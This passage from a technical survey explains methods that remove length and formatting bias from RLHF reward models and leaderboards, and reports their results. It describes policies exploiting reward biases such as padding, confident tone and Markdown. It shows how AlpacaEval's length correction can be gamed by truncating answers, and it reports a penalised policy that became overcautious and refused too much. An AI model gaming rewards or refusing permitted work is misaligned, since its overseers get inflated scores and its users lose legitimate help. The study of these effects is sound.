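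The policies improved nonetheless. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's verdict on each against the average length of its answers. Above 210 tokens, the best policies trained on r_Q beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward at every length, both with PPO and with a second reinforcement-learning algorithm. The comparison is demanding because a policy cannot win by changing the length of its answers, and the search over settings was wider for the ordinary reward and included explicit length penalties. Eight students also preferred the policies trained with ODIN when they compared answers from policies with similar average lengths, though each comparison used only 60 prompts.

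### Replacing the straight line with a curve

A reward model's score can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it, because correlation measures only the linear trend. Suppose the score rises by one point over the first 100 tokens and then stays flat up to 300. If lengths are spread evenly over that range, the best-fitting line rises by 0.26 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line removes the correlation, but the adjusted score still rises by 0.74 over the first 100 tokens and then falls by 0.52 over the next 200. A policy could therefore still raise its score by padding a 40-token answer or shortening a 250-token one.

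Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a curve much like this one in an ordinary reward model, steep up to about 100 tokens and then flat or slightly falling. Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve and removes it:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way, so that it acquires whatever length bias the data contain.
2. Train a small network that receives only an answer's length to predict the reward model's score as closely as it can.
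3. Continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty on any correlation between its score and the small network's prediction.

In the third stage, training switches between the reward model and the small network every eight steps. If the reward model starts to depend on length in a new way, the small network can learn the new curve, and the penalty then applies to it.

The next table shows how often each reward model ranked held-out pairs correctly. All were trained on 30,000 pairs from the HH dataset.

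| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B, longer answer chosen | Qwen2.5 7B, shorter answer chosen | Gemma 2 9B, longer answer chosen | Gemma 2 9B, shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM narrowed the gap far more than ODIN did, and its overall accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary model's. The curve may not account for all of FiMi-RM's advantage over ODIN, since the two methods also differ in their outputs and training.

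Zhao and colleagues then had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. On Qwen, FiMi-RM's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2% against the supervised starting model, compared with 58.9% for ODIN's policy and 58.6% for the ordinary reward model's. Its plain win rate was also the highest, at 67.3%, and its answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 244 for ODIN's. The gains on Gemma were smaller, with a lead over ODIN of 1.5 points in the length-controlled rate and 0.4 in the plain rate. In best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled lead was 1.2 points on Qwen and 3.2 on Gemma. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit any remaining length bias.

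FiMi-RM fits a better curve but divides the credit by the same rule. It still pushes the association between score and length to zero, so in the running example it too would give length a weight of −0.333 if the penalty were strong enough. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may depend on length, because thorough explanations tend to be long.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes PRISM, which handles several attributes together, such as length, tone and sycophancy, and measures them with simple counts or a language-model judge. It penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each attribute, much as ODIN does for length. It also subtracts the two answers' similarity on these attributes from the reward model's lead before computing the loss. The model therefore needs a larger lead on pairs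 with similar answers, which gives those pairs more influence on training. This part of PRISM is a gentler form of matching. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and policies that rely less on shortcuts. The factored CausalRM (2026) instead divides the model's internal representation into two parts, computing the reward from one and leaving the other to hold attributes such as length.

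### Prompts that call for length

ODIN and FiMi-RM each apply a single rule for length to every prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object that the right length depends on the question. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants some detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer.

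Their method, ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), keeps ODIN's two outputs and adds a third that reads only the prompt x and produces a weight w(x). The final reward is

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y).

A large w(x) gives length a large effect on the combined reward, and a w(x) of zero leaves only the quality output. Training uses the ranking loss on the combined reward, ODIN's length and orthogonality losses, and a separate Bradley-Terry loss for each of the two outputs. The length output stays in the reward while the policy trains.

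Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with length balancing in bins of ten tokens, using Vicuna 7B and the WebGPT pairs. A failure is a pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The policies started from a supervised model whose responses averaged 198 tokens.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, "length-sensitive" | Failures, "length-neutral" | Policy's average length |
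|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive data, and Bu and colleagues conclude that both methods overcorrect. These figures are probably the basis for the claim, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that the harm from balancing occurs on prompts that call for long answers.

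But according to an appendix, Bu and colleagues counted a pair as length-neutral if the shorter answer was chosen and as length-sensitive otherwise, regardless of the length the prompt calls for. A question about garlic is therefore "length-sensitive" if the annotator preferred the longer answer, perhaps because the shorter one was wrong. With this definition, a reward model that always picked the longer answer would fail on almost no length-sensitive pairs and on every length-neutral one. A model that ignored length and was right 60% of the time would fail on about 40% of each group.

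Most of the rise from 19.5% to 44.3% is therefore expected when a reward model stops using length as a shortcut. Both corrected models fail more often when the longer answer is better, by seven points for balancing and six for ODIN, which could indicate overcorrection. That effect is much smaller than the doubled failure rate suggests.

The policies provide stronger evidence, at least against balancing. Training on the balanced reward shortened the policy's answers from 198 tokens to 125, even though the reward's correlation with length was only −0.11. This is the hidden penalty on length that the linear model predicts. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy to the ordinary one in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 45%. GPT-4o may have favoured longer answers, which would exaggerate the balanced policy's loss.

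ODIN and balancing had nearly the same failure rates on fixed pairs, but their policies' answers differed in length by 65%. ODIN's policy wrote 206 tokens per answer, slightly more than the starting model. It won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. The linear model predicts the same penalty for both methods, so it doesn't explain the difference in length. ODIN may have met part of its rule by shifting the scores of whole prompts, which would leave a smaller penalty within each prompt.

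ALBM's policy won 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. Its answers were also shorter (228 tokens against 261), so a judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain the result. On pairs from other sources and with other base models, ALBM was always more accurate than balancing and ODIN, but it didn't always beat the ordinary reward model. Compared with the ordinary model, it was 1.7 points ahead on conversations from the HH dataset, 1.7 points behind on Stack Exchange, and 1.2 points behind with Llama 3 8B as the base.

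Bu and colleagues tested whether w(x) had learned what it was meant to, using four categories of questions from a discussion site: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM relied on length more in the categories where people's ratings correlated more with length, while ODIN relied on it little in every category. Four categories is a small sample. The weight w(x) also can't learn why annotators prefer long answers, only which questions they prefer them on. If annotators are easily impressed by padding on some kind of question, ALBM will restore that preference along with the legitimate ones.

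### Length as an instruction

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that ordinary reward models could not make use of a length request in the prompt. When two answers both addressed the question but only one respected the word limit, the models scored that one higher about half the time, even though they were strongly sensitive to length. Prompts in general also had little effect on the models' preferences. When the researchers replaced each prompt with an unrelated one or with the words "empty prompt", the models kept the same preference in 85% to 92% of pairs.

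Their method, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), adds comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes:

- For a chosen answer of 180 words, they add a word limit that the answer breaks, such as 100 words or fewer. The label favours the answer under the original prompt.
- For a rejected answer of 80 words, they add a limit that the answer respects. The label favours the answer under the prompt with the limit.

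The reward model trains on these comparisons together with the ordinary pairs, using the usual loss. Because the same answer appears on both sides, its length, formatting and tone cannot explain the label on their own, so the model has to relate the answer to the prompt.

The second kind of label is necessary, although it is somewhat arbitrary because an answer does not get worse when nobody asks for a particular length. When Cai and colleagues left these labels out, the reward model learned to lower the score whenever a prompt contained a word limit, even if the answer met it. When they left out the first kind, the model learned the opposite. Each half of the added data creates a new shortcut on its own, and the other half cancels it.

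Cai and colleagues tested how well the models judge content by having GPT-4o rewrite every held-out pair twice, once so that the better answer was the longer one and once so that it was the shorter. Across six base models, ordinary reward models ranked 54% to 61% of these pairs correctly, ODIN 56% to 68%, and Rc-BT 70% to 73%. The linear model doesn't predict this gain, because the two answers in each added comparison don't differ in quality or length. Cai and colleagues attribute the gain to the model learning about length explicitly, which removes the need to use it implicitly. A simpler explanation is that the added labels train the model to use the prompt, which makes it better at judging whether an answer fits.

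The improvement carried over to policies. Cai and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, with PPO against two reward models of each kind. With the larger reward model, the policy was judged better than the starting model in 40.3% of comparisons under the ordinary reward, 45.0% under ODIN and 49.3% under Rc-BT. Rc-BT's answers were less than half as long as those from the ordinary reward. But no PPO policy beat its starting model in more than half of the comparisons. A DPO version of the method did better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, raising the figure from 42.5% to 64.3% and shortening answers by 17%.

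## Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

A developer who cannot retrain a reward model can still adjust its scores before training a policy on them. Most adjustments need only the scores and a count of the attribute. They subtract the part of each score that the attribute predicts and differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### A fixed price per token

The crudest correction charges every answer for its length:

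adjusted score = r(x, y) − α · (length of y).

The developer picks α by hand, and a value that suits one reward model may not suit another. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but halves the effect of a given α. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the same penalty, 0.001 points per character, to dozens of reward models. It had no effect on most implicit rewards from DPO, whose values are large, and it made some ordinary reward models prefer short answers. On RewardBench, the average strength of the score-length correlation fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. A penalty can also have side effects on the policy, such as the overconfidence reported in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

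DPO has no separate score to adjust, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the charge into the objective instead. The policy now maximises reward minus α|y| minus the KL penalty, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Solving for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x) + α|y|.

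Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula adds α(|chosen| − |rejected|) to the policy's lead inside the loss. The added term accounts for some of the wins by longer answers, so the policy learns less from them. With α = 0.01, a pair starts training with a gradient weight of 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. In ordinary DPO, both pairs start at 0.5.

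In the running example, ordinary training gives the attribute a weight of 0.267. With plentiful data, the attribute's weights in the policy's implicit reward and the added term must add up to 0.267. An α of 0.1 therefore leaves 0.167 in the policy, an α of 0.267 leaves 0, and an α of 0.6 leaves −0.333, the same penalty that balancing produced.

Park and colleagues tested the length penalty with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on conversations from HH and summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 in HH, and 38 against 35 in the summaries), yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty kept answers much closer to the starting model's length, and GPT-4's judgments hardly changed. Raising β also keeps answers short, but it limits every other change from the starting model too. Among policies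 with similar average lengths, those with a length penalty and a low β had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on summaries than those with a high β and no penalty.

The implicit reward showed little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset. On answers that the policies wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance, even with the penalty. Part of this is expected, because a policy tends to assign its own answers a higher probability than the starting model does, and that difference adds up with every token. Even so, measuring the length bias on the dataset alone would have shown almost nothing to correct.

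### Estimating the slope

Linear projection replaces the hand-picked α with an estimate:

1. Score a large set of answers and measure the attribute in each.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the score from the attribute.
3. Subtract the line's slope times the attribute from every score.

Suppose the slope of score against length is 0.3 points per 100 tokens. Answer A has 400 tokens and scores 2.1, while answer B has 200 tokens and scores 1.7. The correction subtracts 1.2 points from A and 0.6 from B, which leaves 0.9 and 1.1, so B ranks higher. But if half of the slope exists because the longer answers in the set really are better, the correction should subtract only 0.15 points per 100 tokens. The adjusted scores are then 1.5 and 1.4, and A stays ahead. B should rank higher only if more than two thirds of the slope is spurious.

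The scores are identical in both cases, so we cannot determine which correction is right from the scores alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the more general point that the projection removes an association within one set of answers, not a causal effect. In the running example, subtracting the whole slope of 0.6 again leaves the attribute with a weight of −0.333.

Finding the right share requires evidence from outside the scores. A developer with a separate measure of quality can include it in the regression, which lowers the slope from 0.6 to 0.267. A developer can also use the double rewrites of Reber and colleagues.

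The slope can also be wrong because the answers to some prompts all score higher than the answers to others. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have 50 and 100 tokens and score 3.0 and 3.2, while two answers to a hard prompt have 500 and 550 tokens and score 0.0 and 0.2. Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.4 per 100 tokens. A line fitted through all four answers falls by 0.65 per 100 tokens, so subtracting it would increase the reward for length. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length from its answers' scores and lengths before fitting the line avoids this error.

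### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, and they estimate the bias from the scores of other answers of similar length. For each answer, their procedure is:

1. Take a fixed fraction of all the answers, the ones closest to it in length.
2. Give each a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length from the answer in question and D is the distance of the farthest one taken.
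3. Fit a straight line to their scores using these weights, and read off its value at the answer's own length.
4. Once every answer has a value, reduce the weights of answers whose scores lie far from the curve, and fit again. Repeat this three times.
5. Subtract the final value from the answer's score.

This method is locally weighted regression, a standard way to smooth a scatter of points. It handles 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on a single processor, and a few hundred answers give most of the benefit. A simpler version that averages the scores within a fixed window is less reliable. For one implicit reward, that of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, it lowered the RewardBench score from 71.5 to 49.9.

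The method assumes that better answers are on average no longer than worse ones, in other words, that the whole curve is spurious. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance when every prompt asks for brevity, so they multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it. In the example with answers A and B, γ is 1 for the full correction and 0.5 for the half correction.

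Across 33 reward models, the method raised RewardBench scores by 2.9 points on average, and by 3.1 when combined with the fixed penalty. Few models' scores fell, and the largest drop was about one point. But RewardBench favors short answers. Always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in the Chat Hard category. The best value of γ was 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole curve. A developer who tuned γ on this benchmark would get a reward model that penalizes length. Applied to counts of headers, lists and bold text instead, the method gained 1.9 points. Correcting for length and Markdown together gained 2.6, less than the 2.9 from correcting for length alone.

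Huang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B write five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original scores | Length-controlled win rate, corrected scores | Average characters, original | Average characters, corrected |
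|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

Intermediate values of γ mostly gave intermediate results. The fixed penalty did nearly as well, reaching 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX, so most of the gain did not depend on having an accurate curve. These win rates already discount length, and if the discount is too large, it favours any method that shortens answers.

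### Switching off neurons

Another method changes the reward model's internal activations. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for individual neurons that track any of five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They run the reward model on 500 RewardBench examples and correlate each neuron's activation at the last token with each attribute. When the model later scores an answer, they replace the activations of the most strongly correlated neurons with their median values. Those neurons then have the same activations for every answer, so they cannot make a longer answer score higher.

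They compared this with the fixed penalty and with local regression on two reward models, FsfairX and a 2-billion-parameter version of GRM:

| Correction | GRM: Easy | Normal | Hard | FsfairX: Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
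| Neurons set to median | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

Local regression brought GRM's Easy and Hard scores on RM-Bench almost level. On FsfairX, the same method reversed the bias, leaving Hard 20 points above Easy. RM-Bench varies style independently of correctness, so a real link between length and quality cannot explain the reversal. Pooling answers to different prompts may have made the fitted curve too steep.

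Shinoda and colleagues' method changed very little, though they emphasise that it avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard accuracy. In FsfairX they edited only 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons, and Hard accuracy fell slightly. When FsfairX labelled pairs for DPO, it scored the longer answer higher 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after it.

They repeated the policy experiment with the same two policies and reported plain win rates as well. The averages over the four combinations of policy and reward model are:

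| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 53.3% | 2,068 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 47.9% | 1,616 |
| Local regression | 50.9% | 50.4% | 1,807 |
| Neurons set to median | 49.6% | 54.6% | 2,052 |

Both length corrections raised the policies' length-controlled win rate and lowered the plain one. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favours long answers, so the plain rate understates their quality. As with answers A and B, whether the policies improved depends on how much of that preference one regards as a mistake. Editing neurons raised both averages by only one or two points, which is close to the noise in a test of 805 prompts. FsfairX's preference for length did not weaken, so that cannot explain its gain.

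### Removing formatting features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of many thousands of features, of which only a few dozen are active at once. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use published autoencoders to remove a reward model's response to Markdown:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown and copies them with only the markup removed.
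2. The reward model reads both versions, and the autoencoders convert its activations in the first ten layers into features.
3. Each feature gets a score that is high if it is more active on the Markdown version by a large and consistent amount.
4. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero and converts the rest back into activations.

Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and Shinoda and colleagues likewise found most of their neurons in early layers. One feature responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text, whatever the text was about. Another responded to headers and code blocks in software documentation, so removing it may also remove some information about content.

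| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, none | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork, ten features removed | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Skywork, features chosen on RM-Bench | 82.0 | 74.4 | 60.5 |
| Skywork, average difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| Tulu 3, none | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu 3, ten features removed | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tulu 3, Skywork's features removed | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

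SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by 3.4 to 10.3 points across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a mean of 7.3. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The 13.2-point gain that Wang and colleagues cite as SteerRM's best comes from Skywork alone, with features that Sun and colleagues picked using answers from RM-Bench. The features partly carry over between models. Removing Skywork's features from Tulu 3 raised Hard accuracy by 28 points but lowered accuracy on Normal, where both answers have the same style, by 10.

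Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are essential, because subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations left most of the models performing close to chance. This comparison is weak because it subtracts the same vector from every answer, formatted or not. A fairer one would remove only as much of the formatting direction as each answer contains. The main results also lack a control that passes the activations through the autoencoders without removing any features. That step alone changes scores by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points in these layers, so it may account for some of the effect.

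The procedure also works on a Gemma model, raising its Hard score by 5.7 points, and it may also correct for politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy on 200 pairs from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. All of these tests used fixed answers, so they don't show how a policy would respond to the edited reward.

### The same regression on leaderboards

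Leaderboards that rank chat models face the same problem, because their judges also like long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to AlpacaEval's verdicts on a model and its baseline:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ).

Here θ is the model's overall advantage, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The quantity γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects this model. The function tanh flattens out, so increasing the length difference from one standard deviation to two raises the length term by only about a quarter. Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

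The regression estimates φ separately for each model, based on whether the model wins more often on prompts where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. The quality of a good model whose answers are always long therefore still counts in θ. This makes the adjustment safer than subtracting one slope from all answers, but φ still absorbs some real quality if a model's answers are longer on the prompts it handles better.

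The adjustment changed the rankings considerably. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and Claude 3 Opus rose five as its win rate went from 29.0% to 40.4%. Some open models tuned on preferences fell eight places. The adjustment also reduced how much the baseline model's win rate varied when it was told to be brief or detailed, from a range of 22.9% to 64.3% to one of 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for that rise is modest (p = 0.07).

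Anyone who knows the formula can exploit it by cutting a weak model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win at full length. This raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty on large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%. Ordinary changes in length also affect the adjusted rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

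Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four measures of style to the site's Bradley-Terry model: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where each z is the scaled difference between the two answers on one measure. The regression fits the γ's together with the model strengths, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths. Length had by far the largest coefficient, and the three Markdown measures had minor effects. GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, and Claude models rose.

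In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the list. The site, now called Arena, cautions that the analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may accompany better answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that it was still updating its leaderboards in October 2026. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Controlling for loading time is the easiest of these to justify, because it is a property of the service and not of the text.

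## What happens when a policy is optimised against the corrected reward

Developers estimate a correction on a fixed set of answers (the audit distribution) and usually test it on similar answers. Training then moves the policy towards answers that score well under the corrected reward. These new answers (the policy-induced distribution) can be quite different from the audit set, so the correction may not fit them.

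In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue that removing one nuisance attribute from a reward can push the policy towards another. They support this with two proofs, a training experiment on a small language model and a survey of 30 published methods. The proofs are sound, but they conclude more from the experiment than it supports.

### How the pressure moves

Suppose a reward model favours long, confident answers, and a developer removes the preference for length. On the audit set, length no longer predicts the score, and the preference for confidence is unchanged. The effect on the policy depends on how length and confidence are related in the answers it can write. If hedging takes extra words, the old reward for length partly offset the penalty for hedging. Without that offset, the policy gains more reward by dropping hedges, so its answers become more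 confident even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

This formula includes the starting policy π_ref but not the audit set. It also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. Halving every score leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged, but it has the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Most corrections change the spread of the scores, so a policy can behave differently after a correction simply because the reward has become weaker or stronger, and ranking accuracy does not measure this change.

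### Classifying the result

Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting point, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They measure the difference in average quality and check whether the average of any untargeted nuisance attribute has changed.

| Average quality | Other nuisance attributes unchanged | Another nuisance attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
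| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts. If a length correction made the policy less flattering without changing quality, that would count as substitution in the table, though most developers would welcome it. The labels are more useful with the direction of each change beside them.

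The result can also depend on the audit set. If a developer estimates one length correction from human labels and another from a language model's labels, the two corrections may differ, and the resulting policies may fall in different cells.

### Why no audit score can tell the outcomes apart

The proof needs only three attributes of each answer: its length, its confidence and its quality. People care only about quality, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. In the audit set the three are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality.

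Suppose four starting policies produce answers with the same means and variances but different correlations. If the attributes are normally distributed and β is 1, removing length from the reward lowers a policy's average quality by the correlation between length and quality, and its average confidence by the correlation between length and confidence.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
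|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row. Any score that a developer computes from the audit set is therefore the same too, even one that uses the true quality of every answer. (The published proof gives length and confidence a correlation of +0.5, so confidence falls in the two middle rows. A negative correlation works equally well and matches the hedging example.)

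This is an existence proof, and it relies on an audit set that is unrelated to the starting policy. If a developer knows β and audits on answers sampled from the starting policy, they can weight each answer by exp(r/β) and estimate every change in the table without training anything. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The estimate becomes unreliable once the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

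Audit scores can still predict policy performance fairly well on average. Wen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised policies against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and its policies' performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Correlations of this size are useful for choosing between a good reward model and a poor one, but less useful for deciding whether a particular correction did what its developer intended.

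The second proof shows that testing both policies on their own answers is enough to identify which of the six outcomes occurred, because the outcomes are defined by averages over those answers. In practice, the test requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward and a list of attributes to track. It can miss changes in attributes that aren't on the list, and changes that leave an attribute's average the same, such as when half the answers become more confident and half less.

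### A length penalty on a small model

For the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this algorithm the policy writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward was

score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

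They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained each version for 600 steps with four random seeds, which gave twelve policies. Two of the tests measured knowledge: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. On TriviaQA the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answer.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
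|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned after an objection | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

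Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence is uninformative.

The stronger penalty (λ = 8) shortened answers by 17% and did not change MMLU accuracy, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and the policy became more confident. Training without the penalty barely changed these measures, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution. At λ = 4, the same changes are smaller and hard to distinguish from chance. Sycophancy (last row) showed no trend.

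Their explanation is the one in the hedging example. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) had found that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it states higher confidence. Dropping hedges also shortens the answer, so a length penalty and the reward model both favour it.

### What the experiment leaves open

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Higher confidence accounts for 4 of those points and lower accuracy for the other 15. Displacement onto confidence would explain why a policy sounds surer of the same answers, but it does not obviously explain why the policy gave fewer correct ones. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, and they did not count refusals, which the grader would presumably mark as wrong.

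Accuracy also varied between the twelve runs. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would explain only about three percentage points either way, so some runs must have lost far more accuracy than others.

The penalty was also large. At λ = 8, an answer that is 100 tokens shorter gains 8 points, and on the Bradley-Terry scale an 8-point lead means that 99.97% of people prefer the answer. At λ = 4, the figure is still 98%. There was also little length bias to remove. Without any penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and in a separate test by the same researchers, this reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. By the paper's definition, a correction must reduce the score's reliance on length, but a penalty this large may instead have turned a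 slight preference for long answers into a strong preference for short ones.

The experiment was a harsh case because it combined a blunt penalty with a small policy that had little factual knowledge to lose. A correction matched to the size of the bias might not cause this harm. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite problems in another set-up. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao et al., 2025) applied a fixed length penalty in PPO to three larger models, using a different reward model. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too much. That observation is qualitative, and the paper did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

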